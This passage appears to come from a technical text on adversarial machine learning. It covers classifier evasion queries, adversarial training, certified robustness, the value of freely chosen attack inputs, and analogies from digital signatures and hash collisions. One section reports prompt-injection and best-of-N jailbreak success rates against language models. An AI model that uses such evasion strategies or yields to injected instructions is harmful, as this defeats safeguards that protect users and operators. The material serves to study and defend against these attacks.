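In the algorithm for continuous features, the attacker copies almost the whole classifier. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) show in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* that she doesn't need to. They consider classifiers that divide the input space into two sets, at least one of which is convex. A set is *convex* if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Both sides of a linear classifier are convex. So is the set of inputs accepted by an anomaly detector that accepts everything within a sphere around normal behaviour.

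If the blocked set is convex, the attacker can test a whole range of costs with a few queries. The inputs that cost at most C form a diamond-shaped body around x₀ with 2n corners, each of which raises or lowers one feature as far as C allows. If the filter blocks every corner, it also blocks everything between them, because the blocked set is convex, so no input costing C or less will pass. If it accepts a corner, the MAC is at most C. The attacker starts with one cost known to be too low and one known to be sufficient, tests a value between them, and repeats with the narrower range.

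Let L be the number of binary search steps needed to bring the two bounds within a factor of 1 + τ of each other, where τ is the excess cost she will tolerate. The whole search takes at most 2nL queries. For example, with 1,000 features, bounds that start a factor of 1,024 apart, and a tolerance of 10%, L is 7 and the limit is 14,000 queries.

Nelson and colleagues also give a version that searches in one direction for about √L steps before checking the others. It needs on the order of L + √L·n queries, which is an improvement when L is large. They prove that no method can guarantee success with fewer queries than the larger of n and L, so in the worst case the attacker needs at least one query per feature.

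At the end, the attacker has one accepted input close to the lowest cost and knows little about the rest of the boundary. In general, the number of queries needed to reconstruct a convex set grows exponentially with n. A filter can therefore be easy to evade even when it is impractical to copy.

Other combinations are harder for the attacker. If only the accepted set is convex, it may touch the diamond between the corners, where corner queries would miss it. Nelson and colleagues handle this case with a random walk that samples the accepted set and repeatedly cuts away regions far from x₀. It takes about n⁵ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is efficient in theory, but with 1,000 features it means about 10¹⁵ queries.

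If the blocked set is convex and the attacker measures cost by straight-line distance (the ℓ2 norm), any method needs exponentially many queries in the worst case to guarantee an input whose cost is within a fixed percentage of the MAC. The inputs within a given cost form a round ball, which has no small set of corners to check. This limit applies only if the attacker needs an input with nearly the minimum cost. If she accepts a cost slightly more than √n times the minimum, the search over 2n directions is again enough.

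A payload fits easily into these searches. If the advertisement must keep a link to the seller's website, changing that feature carries an infinite penalty, so the attacker leaves it out of the search. The assumption about queries is less realistic, because Nelson and colleagues let the attacker submit any combination of features, while a spammer must write an email that produces them. The filter's responses may also be noisy or hard to observe.

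### Training on altered inputs

Adversarial training, the method behind Madry and colleagues' MNIST defence, is a direct response to this kind of search, because it tries to move the decision boundary away from each input. Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters, θ, to reduce its average *loss*, a number that is high when the network gives the wrong label. Adversarial training instead solves

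min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in N(x) of loss(θ; x′, y) ]

where x is a training input, y is its true label, and N(x) contains the inputs within the perturbation budget. For each batch of training inputs, an attack searches for the x′ that gives the inner maximum, and the training program then adjusts θ to reduce the loss there.

*Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on robust networks by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), explains why adversarial training gives no guarantee. The attack used in training can only approximate the worst possible change to an input, so it may miss more harmful ones. After training, experimenters can measure robustness only with the attacks they know. If ten attacks on the watch advertisement fail, an eleventh may still work. Programs that clean an input before classification have the same weakness.

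### Certificates

A *certificate* for an input x is a radius R with a proof that every input x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ R gets the same label as x. Linear classifiers are easy to certify. In the spam filter example, the filter still blocks the required advertisement after up to eight harmless words are added, so the advertisement's certificate against added words is eight. If the features are continuous and the score is w·x + b, the straight-line distance from x to the boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector.

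A classifier's robustness is separate from whether that robustness can be certified. Brau and colleagues note that a linear classifier with small margins has proven but tiny radii, and that another model may be hard to fool even though nobody can prove it.

For neural networks and changes measured in the ℓ2 norm, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names two approaches as currently the strongest. One is to build a network with limited sensitivity. A network with *Lipschitz constant* λ can change its vector of scores by at most λ times the change in the input. Designers usually aim for λ = 1, by making sure that no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. If the highest score leads the runner-up by a margin m, the label cannot change within

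R = m / (√2 · λ)

because the difference between two scores can shrink by at most √2 · λ for each unit of distance. With m = 1 and λ = 1, R is about 0.71. Computing it takes a single run of the network.

The other approach, randomized smoothing, needs no knowledge of the network's internal structure. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f and build a smoothed classifier g from it. The label g(x) is the one that f gives most often to copies of x with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel. Suppose there are two labels, f labels a noisy copy of x "stop sign" with probability p greater than ½, and an attacker adds a change δ. The certified radius follows from the worst f that is consistent with p:

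1. The noisy copies of the altered image are centred on x + δ. The smoothed classifier keeps its label if f labels more than half of them "stop sign".
2. The worst f uses "stop sign" for images that are likely as noisy copies of x but unlikely as noisy copies of x + δ. The ratio of those two likelihoods at a point u depends only on how far u lies in the direction of δ. So the worst f is linear, and labels u "stop sign" when δ·(u − x) ≤ t, for some threshold t.
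3. For noisy copies of x, the quantity δ·(u − x) has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖δ‖. Since f must label a share p of them "stop sign", t = σ‖δ‖Φ⁻¹(p). Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.
4. For noisy copies of x + δ, the same quantity has mean ‖δ‖² and the same standard deviation. The worst f therefore labels a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ) of them "stop sign".
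5. This share is more than ½ as long as ‖δ‖ is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5, a probability of 0.90 gives a radius of 0.64, and 0.99 gives 1.16. With more than two labels, R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most common label and the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone. More noise increases the radius for a given p but also makes the images harder to recognise, which lowers p.

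Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the procedure estimates it by running f on many noisy copies of the image and uses a cautious lower bound instead. The experiments used 100,000 copies per image and allowed a 0.1% chance that the returned radius was too large.

### What a certificate says about other inputs

A certificate for the watch advertisement covers that message and everything within R of it, for one fixed classifier and one way of measuring distance. It guarantees a stable label, which is useful only if the label is correct. With randomized smoothing, the guarantee applies to g, an ideal average that the running system estimates from a limited number of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker who stays inside the radius may still be able to bring the two leading labels so close that the system often abstains.

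The certificate does not cover an advertisement for pills that lies outside the radius. Two filters can both block every message within R of the watch advertisement, making R a valid certificate for both, while one blocks the pill advertisement and the other accepts it. The proof uses only the margin or the probability p measured at x₀, so any other input needs a new certificate computed from its own margin or probability.

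Certifying every input would also fail to stop an attacker who is free to choose the input. A network with a known Lipschitz constant gives a certificate for any input with a clear leading label, including inputs it gets wrong. Brau and colleagues observe that if a model is confidently wrong about an input, the certificate only shows that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. For example, the filter accepts Draft D and will keep accepting it however many harmless words the spammer adds.

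### How strong certificates are in 2026

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the best results so far for certificates from Lipschitz networks, which involve no sampling error. The paper uses two standard photograph collections, CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has larger images in a thousand classes. It measures *certified robust accuracy*, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and can certify at a given ℓ2 radius, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

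| Images | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The CIFAR-10 network also learned from artificially generated images. On ImageNet at radius 1, the previous best Lipschitz network in their comparison had reached 14.2%. The improvement at the smaller radius was slight because an earlier network trained with generated images had already reached 40.7%. Randomized smoothing has long done better at radius 1. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues used it to certify 37% of a sample of ImageNet pictures at that radius, with a small chance of error for each picture. Smoothing's main disadvantage is that it is slow. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with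 calculation, and reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing at nearly ten times the speed.

These are averages over random starting inputs, but somebody who needs to protect one picture can compute the certificate for that picture. A successful certificate covers only small changes. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 lets an attacker change one pixel by 36 of the 255 brightness levels, or a thousand pixels by about one level each. A radius of 1 lets an attacker change a thousand pixels by about eight levels each. A sticker that changes 500 pixels by 100 levels each has an ℓ2 size of almost 9. The certificates therefore protect against an attacker limited to N(x₀), but not against a vandal with stickers or a pirate who crops the picture, because both can use anything in K(x₀).

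### When the defender knows which input matters

If the defender knows x₀ in advance, slow methods become practical. Even when f gives every noisy copy the same label, the number of copies limits the radius that smoothing can certify. Certifying a radius of 4σ with 99.9% confidence takes about 100,000 copies. That is a lot of computation to repeat for every image a system receives, but it can easily be done overnight for a single image. *Complete verification*, which either proves that no harmful change exists within a radius or finds one, is too slow for large networks that must respond in real time. For one known input and a small enough network, the defender can run it before deploying the system.

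This works best when the attacker's input is a digital file. A stop sign at a known junction is one object, but a car's camera captures a different image of it from every distance and in every kind of light. A certificate for one photograph of the sign may not cover another.

The defender can also adjust the classifier around content that the attacker cannot give up. In the linear filter, suppose the watch advertisement must include the seller's web address. If the defender adds 3.0 to the weight of that address, the message scores 7.0 and needs 15 harmless words instead of nine. The defender could also let the filter count at most eight harmless words per message. Adding words could then never bring the required advertisement below 0, so the filter would always block it. Drafts A, B and C could still pass with a few added words, and draft D with none. The limit would also block some legitimate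 messages that contain suspicious words and rely on many harmless ones to get through.

Knowing x₀ also helps the defender detect the attacker's search. Nelson and colleagues remark that attackers who send queries close to their ideal instance make their intentions much easier to infer. A mail provider that already has a copy of the watch advertisement can look for accounts receiving thousands of slight variations of it.

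The defender may also be able to make the attacker's measurements unreliable. Barreno and colleagues proposed small random shifts in the decision boundary against attackers who depend on one input. The searches described here all assume a fixed classifier that always gives the same answer to the same query. Lowd and Meek left open how well their approach would work against a noisy or frequently retrained filter. Five years later, Nelson and colleagues still listed as an open problem a classifier that adapts while the attacker queries it.

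## How free choice makes an attack easier

An attacker with a fixed starting input x₀ can win only if some allowed change to that input leads to an error. With ∃ for "there exists", the condition is

∃ x in A(x₀) : f(x) ≠ y(x)

Let S be the set of starting inputs that would suit an attacker who is free to choose. This attacker needs

∃ x₀ in S, ∃ x in A(x₀) : f(x) ≠ y(x)

If the required input is in S, the second condition holds whenever the first does, so more choice never removes a possible attack, though it may not add one.

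### The chance that one of several candidates fails

A starting input is breakable if at least one allowed change to it produces an error, and v is the share of S that is breakable. If a benchmark reports 95% robust accuracy, v is at least 0.05 and could be higher, because the experimenters' attack may have missed some errors.

An attacker who receives one random starting input has a chance v of winning. If he has K candidates and their weaknesses are independent, each candidate is safe with probability 1 − v, and all of them are safe with probability (1 − v)^K. The chance that at least one is breakable is therefore

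1 − (1 − v)^K

With v = 0.05 and K = 50, this is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

| Share breakable | 1 candidate | 10 candidates | 50 candidates | 200 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

The defender needs a robust accuracy of about 99.9% to limit an attacker with 50 candidates to a 5% chance of success. An attacker with a fixed starting input doesn't appear in the table, because that input is either breakable or not. In the linear spam filter, for example, draft D passed unchanged, while the required advertisement needed nine extra words.

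### Finding the easy starting inputs

Choosing the starting input can also reduce the number of queries an attack needs. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) measured this reduction for an attacker who has a large pool of pictures and wants to cause a few errors with as few queries as possible. The target was an adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10 photographs. The attacker could see its confidence scores and had several networks of his own for the same task.

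An attacker first altered each of 1,000 photographs to fool his own networks. He then ranked the altered photographs, starting with those that had fooled the most networks in the fewest steps, and submitted each one once to the target network in that order. He needed 20.4 queries on average to get ten successes. An attacker who took the photographs in random order, and worked on each until it succeeded or reached a query limit, needed 24,054.

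Most of this saving came from being able to give up on a photograph. Submitting the same altered photographs once each in random order took 100.8 queries for ten successes, so the ranking accounts for only the last factor of five. An attacker who needs one particular photograph doesn't have that option, and with the same kind of attack, about a third of the photographs yielded no error within the query limit.

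On ImageNet, where the attacker wanted a specific wrong label, the first success took 28 queries when the starting inputs were ranked and 15,046 when they were in random order. These savings depended on the attacker's own networks. Without them, Suya and colleagues ranked the original ImageNet pictures by the target's confidence scores, and the first success took 32,490 queries, compared with 22,178 in random order. Choosing the starting input freely saves no effort if the attacker can't tell which inputs are easy to attack.

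### The test set attack

An attacker who is free to choose his inputs may not need to alter them. In the test set attack, he submits only ordinary inputs, so an input is breakable exactly when the classifier already misclassifies it, and v equals the natural error rate r. Every defence that Gilmer and colleagues surveyed had some errors on ordinary test data, so a single random input would sometimes be enough. An attacker who can keep drawing new inputs succeeds within m tries with probability 1 − (1 − r)^m.

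People already fool image classifiers for fun by choosing what to photograph. "Not Hotdog" is a phone app that detects whether a picture shows a hot dog, and it is reasonably accurate on ordinary photographs. Gilmer and colleagues searched Twitter for its failures and found that users had fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. The users needed the freedom to point the camera at anything they liked, but they didn't need access to the app's model or training data, or, apparently, any expertise in machine learning.

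Some attackers profit every time the classifier fails. In a lecture, *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018), Ian Goodfellow pointed out that such an attacker can find one input that the classifier gets wrong and send it again at every opportunity. Designers usually assume that test inputs are independent of each other and come from the same distribution as the training data. Repeating an input breaks the independence assumption, whereas most research on adversarial examples looks at attackers who break the distribution assumption by altering inputs.

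Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, calculated how much damage the repeated attack does. Suppose the attacker may submit m inputs. Let E be the average number of tries up to and including the first mistake. The attacker always makes one try, and with probability 1 − r it fails and he is back where he started, so

E = 1 + (1 − r)E, which gives E = 1/r

A classifier that is 98% accurate on ordinary images has r = 0.02, so an attacker needs 50 tries on average to find an error. Suppose he may submit 10,000 inputs, as many as the CIFAR-10 test set contains, and finds his first error on the 50th. If he submits that same image for the remaining 9,950 inputs, the classifier gets 9,951 of the 10,000 wrong, an error rate of 99.51%.

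Goodfellow gives the general formula as

r̃ = (m − 1/r) / m

where r̃ is the error rate under the attack. The formula counts only the copies and leaves out the first mistake itself, so here it gives 99.50% instead of 99.51%. For any r above zero, r̃ approaches 100% as m grows, so an attacker with enough time can make almost every answer wrong.

For r̃ to stay at 5%, (m − 1/r)/m must equal 0.05, so 1/r = 0.95m. With 10,000 submissions, 1/r is 9,500 and r is about 0.0001, which means the first mistake must not turn up until the attacker has used 95% of his submissions.

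Even this requirement is too lenient. The formula assumes that the first mistake arrives on schedule, after 1/r tries. When 1/r is close to m, the attacker sometimes finds no mistake at all, but sometimes he finds one early and can repeat it thousands of times. The exact average follows from the fact that submission n is wrong if the first mistake came at or before n, which has probability 1 − (1 − r)^n. Averaging this over all m submissions gives

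1 − (1 − r)(1 − (1 − r)^m) / (rm)

| Natural error rate | Goodfellow's formula | Exact average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 99.50% | 99.51% |
| 0.001 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 0.0001 | 0% | 37% |
| 0.00001 | below zero | 4.8% |

To keep the average to 5%, the natural error rate therefore has to be about 0.00001, a tenth of Goodfellow's figure. This correction strengthens his argument, because he believes that for many tasks even the best possible classifier would make mistakes on well over 0.0001 of ordinary inputs.

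The attack is slower when the attacker needs a specific wrong label. As a rough model, Goodfellow divides r by the number of labels. For the ten labels of CIFAR-10, r falls from 0.02 to 0.002, so the attacker needs 500 tries on average but still reaches an error rate of about 95%. A speech recogniser can output any sentence, so the number of possible labels is enormous and waiting for the right mistake is impractical.

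Goodfellow uses the attack to argue for classifiers that keep changing after deployment. Gilmer and colleagues put more weight on reducing natural errors, with Goodfellow dissenting.

### Errors too rare to find by sampling

An attacker may quickly find errors even in a classifier with a natural error rate of 0.00001, because he can do more than draw ordinary inputs at random. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied this with an artificial task in which they knew the true label of every input. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on. The label depends only on the distance from the centre, so an attacker can move a point anywhere on its sphere without changing its true label.

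They trained a network on 50 million random points and tested it on 10 million more from each sphere. It made no errors. Then they searched for errors with an attack that repeats two steps:

1. Move the point slightly in the direction that most increases the network's loss.
2. Rescale the point so that it is back on its sphere.

The attack found errors. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average 0.18 from a random starting point. For comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

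A test on 20 million points can only show that errors are rarer than roughly one in ten million. For a simpler network, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues could estimate the rate by calculation. This network labels a point "outer" if

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² > 1

where the z's are the point's coordinates after a rotation and the α's come from training. It labels every point correctly only if all 500 α's lie between about 0.59 (1/1.3²) and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of them were outside that range, yet the estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰.

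The network can be this accurate because α's that are too high cancel α's that are too low at a random point. The squared coordinates of a point on the inner sphere add up to 1, and at a random point that total is spread over all 500 coordinates, so the sum weighted by the α's is close to their average. An attacker who knows the α's can pick one that is greater than 1 and submit the point where that coordinate is 1 and the rest are 0. The weighted sum then equals that single α, and the network wrongly answers "outer". This attack takes one try, compared with about 10²⁰ for an attacker drawing random points.

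Gilmer and colleagues summarise the study as showing that an attacker can reliably find errors even when the error rate is below 10⁻⁸. That figure depends on calculated rates like this one, because a test with 20 million points could not have measured it.

### How close the nearest error must be

The spheres study also proves a link between the error rate and the distance to the nearest error. If a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, in n dimensions, then the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

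Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The proof has three steps:

1. Of all error regions that cover a share μ of the sphere, the one farthest from the average point is a cap, the piece that a single flat cut removes. This is an older theorem in geometry.
2. In high dimensions, any one coordinate of a random point is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. Most of the sphere therefore lies close to the equator, whichever direction the cap faces.
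3. A cap that covers a share μ must therefore begin at a height of about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n above the equator, and that is roughly how far the average point is from it.

In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% limits the average distance to about 0.10. Reducing the rate to one in ten million raises the limit only to about 0.23. The networks that Gilmer, Metz and colleagues measured came close to this limit, despite large differences in design.

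The distances cluster tightly around their average, so an attacker with a budget slightly above that average can succeed from almost any starting point, even one he didn't choose. With a budget well below the average, he can succeed from only a few starting points, so being able to choose one of them becomes valuable.

### How far the spheres resemble real images

The first limit on this result is that it applies only to classifiers that make errors. When Gilmer, Metz and colleagues gave the simpler network an unlimited supply of training points, it learned a boundary with no errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that classifies almost every point correctly, even under attack. It links any two points whose distance is below a threshold slightly above √2. Two random points on the inner sphere are nearly always about √2 apart, so the method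 links the points on that sphere into one group. Points on the outer sphere are too far apart to be linked and stay isolated.

Real images also differ from points on a sphere, which is the same in every direction, because MNIST digits vary much more in some directions than in others. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues used this to construct a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of MNIST images but lies at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from MNIST images. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. Its errors were therefore much closer than its error rate required, and a better network could keep its errors farther away without making fewer of them. Adversarial training has already increased robustness on MNIST in this way.

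*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, presents the sphere bound as a warning about geometry that probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. The theorem doesn't give a minimum number of nearby errors for a photograph classifier. But the experiment supports the more modest conclusion that, for any classifier, finding no errors in millions of random inputs doesn't rule out errors that a directed search would find.

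### When free choice gains little

The formula 1 − (1 − v)^K assumes that candidates succeed or fail independently. If all 50 candidates share the same weaknesses, they either all work or all fail, and the chance that at least one works stays at 5% instead of rising to 92%.

Tests of language models show that repeated attacks can succeed less often than they would if each attempt were independent. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals but still falls* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Independent attempts would have succeeded about 38% of the time with ten and 99% with a hundred. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026)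 quotes lower rates for a later model, 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with about 3% for 15 independent attempts.

One possible reason is that some cases are much harder than others, so repeated attempts on a hard case keep failing. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models each harmful request to a language model as having its own chance of getting through, drawn from a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, so the average chance is θ = α/(α + β). An attacker who switches to a new random request at every try fails all N tries with probability (1 − θ)^N. If he stays with one random request, that probability shrinks only in proportion to N^(−α), which is much slower.

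For example, α = 0.5 and β = 9.5 give an average success chance of 5% per try. An attacker who makes fifty tries with a new request each time succeeds about 92% of the time, but one who must keep the same request succeeds only about 60% of the time. Even after 500 tries, the attacker with one request still fails in about 13% of cases. The difference comes entirely from being able to switch to a new request when one is hard.

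Free choice also adds little if one weakness affects nearly every input, as with the background attack on MNIST digits. Similarly, a simple attack on an undefended image classifier can often find an error from most starting images by shifting every pixel by a fixed amount, up or down according to the gradient.

Some attackers have few candidates because few inputs would serve their purpose. Someone who wants to harass a particular person may have only three compromising pictures of them. With v = 0.05, there is a 14% chance that at least one is breakable.

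### When failed tries are expensive

Research on attacks usually counts all queries equally. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that a query costs much more if the system flags it as prohibited, because the attacker may then lose his account. They calculate the cost of an attack as

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the system flags, c₀ is the small cost of any query, and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one. In their tests on ImageNet, half or more of the queries in every existing attack would have been flagged. The most economical one, RayS, took a median of 328 queries per image, of which 244 were flagged.

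Debenedetti and colleagues designed versions of these attacks that replace many flagged queries with harmless ones, which cuts the number flagged by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. An attacker who submits unchanged prohibited pictures can't make this substitution, because every picture either gets through or is flagged. If the filter misses 2% of them, he triggers 49 flags on average before his first success. That may still be too many. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender.

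The effect is greatest when one failure can end the attack. Suppose each failed try leads to the attacker's arrest with probability q, and he otherwise moves on to a new candidate. His chance P of ever succeeding satisfies

P = v + (1 − v)(1 − q)P, so P = v / (v + (1 − v)q)

With v = 0.05, P is 84% if q is 1%, 34% if q is 10%, and 5% if every failure leads to arrest. In the last case, an attacker with unlimited candidates is no more likely to succeed than an attacker with one.

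### A guarded entrance and a fake-image detector

Goodfellow gives an example of each extreme. In the first, a guard photographs everyone who arrives at a secure building, and a face recognition system checks them against a list of people allowed in. An intruder wears glasses with patterned frames meant to make the system recognise him as someone on the list. If he can only test the glasses at the entrance, a failure may get him arrested, and returning with different glasses is even riskier. The useful measurement here is the share of people who could get in with such glasses, because a low share deters attackers from trying.

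The second example is a detector for fake images. An attacker who wants to damage a political cause can choose among many fakes and needs only one that the detector accepts. He can upload candidates from anonymous accounts and see which ones get flagged, at almost no risk. If the detector misses 1% of fakes, he needs 100 candidates on average, and 300 independent candidates give him a 95% chance that at least one gets through. He can then spread the successful image widely. Goodfellow notes that the detector's approval could make the image more credible than it would be without a detector.

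The two systems could have the same error rate on random inputs and still offer very different protection, because the intruder has to start from his own face and faces consequences for each failed attempt.

A private copy of the face recognition system removes much of this difference. If the system is on sale, a group can buy one and test its members with many pairs of glasses away from the building. Suppose 1% of people can get in with the right glasses. Without a copy, the first member to try has a 1% chance of getting in and will probably be arrested if the attempt fails. A group of 200 with a copy has an 87% chance of finding at least one member who can get in, and it can send only that person. The error rate still matters because the person sent also needs the skills for the mission. If only five members have them, the chance falls to about 5%. Goodfellow regards this as a mitigating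 factor, not a complete defence.

The group may not even need an exact copy, because inputs that fool one model often fool others. Goodfellow's 2018 lecture shows results by Liu and colleagues, who altered images to fool four networks at once and then tested them on a fifth. The fifth network's accuracy was between 0% and 6%. This works less well against defended networks. When Suya and colleagues used ordinary networks to attack their adversarially trained one, only about one altered photograph in ten fooled it. An attacker who had to use one particular photograph would probably fail at that rate, but the attacker with 1,000 photographs had about a hundred successes.

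## The same distinction in digital signatures and hash functions

Long before anyone altered a photograph to fool a neural network, cryptographers distinguished between attackers who must use a particular input and attackers who can choose their own. For some systems, they can also say how much computation that choice saves.

A *digital signature* is a number that shows who approved a message. The signer computes it from the message and her secret key, and anyone can check it with her matching public key. A forger tries to find a message that the signer never signed and a signature for it that passes this check.

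Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, list four ways to break a signature scheme, from the most damaging to the least:

1. *Total break.* The forger computes the secret key.
2. *Universal forgery.* The forger finds an efficient method that signs messages as well as the signer's own, perhaps without learning the key.
3. *Selective forgery.* The forger signs one particular message that he settled on in advance.
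4. *Existential forgery.* The forger signs at least one message but has no control over which, so it may be nonsense.

An attacker who needs a bank's signature on one particular payment order is attempting selective forgery. His starting input is fixed and he can't change it at all, because an order with one altered digit is a different message. In existential forgery, the attacker can choose the message, much as a critic who wants one documented mistake from a classifier can choose the input.

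A toy version of RSA, an early signature scheme, shows how different the two goals are. The verifier cubes the signature, divides by 33 and checks that the remainder equals the message. Real keys use a number hundreds of digits long instead of 33. A forger who picks 5 as a signature gets 125, which leaves a remainder of 26, so 5 is a valid signature for message 26. This existential forgery takes two multiplications and a division. To forge a signature for message 6, he has to find a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 6, and with real keys nobody knows an efficient way to do that without the secret key.

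The forger can still succeed if the signer will sign other messages for him. In RSA, the signature of a product is the product of the signatures. The forger asks for signatures on 2 and 3 and receives 29 and 9. Their product is 261, which leaves a remainder of 30 when divided by 33. Since 30³ = 27,000 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 33, 30 is a valid signature for message 6.

Which messages a forger can get signed is therefore a separate question from which message he must forge. Goldwasser and colleagues rank attacks by the forger's access to signatures, from having only the public key to requesting signatures on any messages he likes, choosing each one after seeing the earlier signatures. They consider this last attack realistic because a notary has to sign more or less whatever people bring in.

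A signature scheme can be strong against one kind of access and worthless against another. In Michael Rabin's scheme, a signature is a square root of the message modulo a public number n, the product of two secret primes. For a forger who sees only signatures on messages he didn't choose, selective forgery is as hard as factoring n. A forger who can choose a message picks a random x and asks for a signature on x² modulo n. If n = 77 and x = 10, the message is 23, the remainder when 100 is divided by 77. The signer may return 45, another square root of 23. The greatest common divisor of 10 + 45 and 77 is 11, one of the secret primes, so the forger can factor n, which is a total break.

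### Why the standard definition rules out the easiest forgery

The standard definition assumes a forger with the most access and the easiest goal. A scheme is secure if no efficient forger who can request signatures adaptively has more than a *negligible* chance of an existential forgery. "Negligible" means that, as the keys get longer, the chance eventually falls below 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and so on, where k sets the key length.

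An attacker who can achieve any of the other three goals can also produce at least one forgery, so ruling out existential forgery rules out all four. The designer also doesn't have to guess which messages matter, which would be hard because a random-looking string may be nonsense to a bank but a valid encryption key to another program. Goldwasser and colleagues emphasise that the security of their scheme doesn't depend on the set of messages or on how likely each one is.

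The alternative is to require every valid message to contain something like a payload, such as a 40-bit checksum at the end. A forger who starts from random RSA signatures then gets an acceptable message only about once in 2⁴⁰ (roughly a trillion) tries. Designers used this remedy in practice, but it stops only that attack, and the protection depends on the message format.

Goldwasser and colleagues met the stricter definition by proving that anyone who could forge signatures in their scheme could also factor large numbers efficiently. The scheme is therefore secure if factoring is hard, which nobody has proved. In *How To Sign Given Any Trapdoor Function*, Bellare and Micali reached the same level of security from a more general assumption.

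### Matching a given input or finding any match

Signers usually sign a short summary of a message instead of the message itself. A *hash function* H turns an input of almost any length into this summary, a string of n bits called the *hash*. If two messages have the same hash, a signature on one is also valid for the other.

*Second-preimage resistance* of a hash function H means an attacker given an input M cannot feasibly find a different input M′ with H(M′) = H(M). *Collision resistance* means the attacker cannot feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash, even when free to choose both.

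Suppose H behaves as if every hash were an independent random string. Each new input matches the hash of a given M with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the attacker needs 2ⁿ tries on average, by the same calculation as for the test set attack. An attacker who needs any collision can compare all the hashes he has computed with each other. From q inputs he gets q(q − 1)/2 pairs, each of which matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The expected number of matches is

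q(q − 1)/2 × 2⁻ⁿ ≈ q² / 2ⁿ⁺¹

and reaches 1 when q is about 1.4 × 2^(n/2). The same arithmetic explains why 23 people are enough for an even chance that two of them share a birthday, while it takes 253 for an even chance that somebody shares yours.

The table gives approximate costs for a 160-bit hash and an attacker who can compute 10¹⁸ hashes per second.

| Goal | Hashes needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
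| Match one given input | 2¹⁶⁰, or 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ | 5 × 10²² years |
| Match any of 2⁴⁰ given inputs | 2¹²⁰, or 1.3 × 10³⁶ | 42 billion years |
| Find any matching pair | 2⁸⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 14 days |

Having to include a particular payload hardly slows down an attacker who is looking for two messages with the same hash. If a contract has 80 places where either of two wordings would do, it has 2⁸⁰ versions that all mean the same thing. The attacker can prepare that many versions of a fair contract and of a fraudulent one, then look for a fair version and a fraudulent version that have the same hash.

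Two widely used hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1, are much weaker than these figures suggest, but only against attackers who choose both inputs. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues published collisions for MD5, a 128-bit function, in 2004, and a laptop can now find one in seconds. In 2017, researchers at CWI Amsterdam and Google produced two PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash after about 2⁶³ computations, well below the 2⁸⁰ expected for a 160-bit function. Finding a second preimage remains impractical for both functions. The best known general attack on a given MD5 hash takes about 2¹²³ steps.

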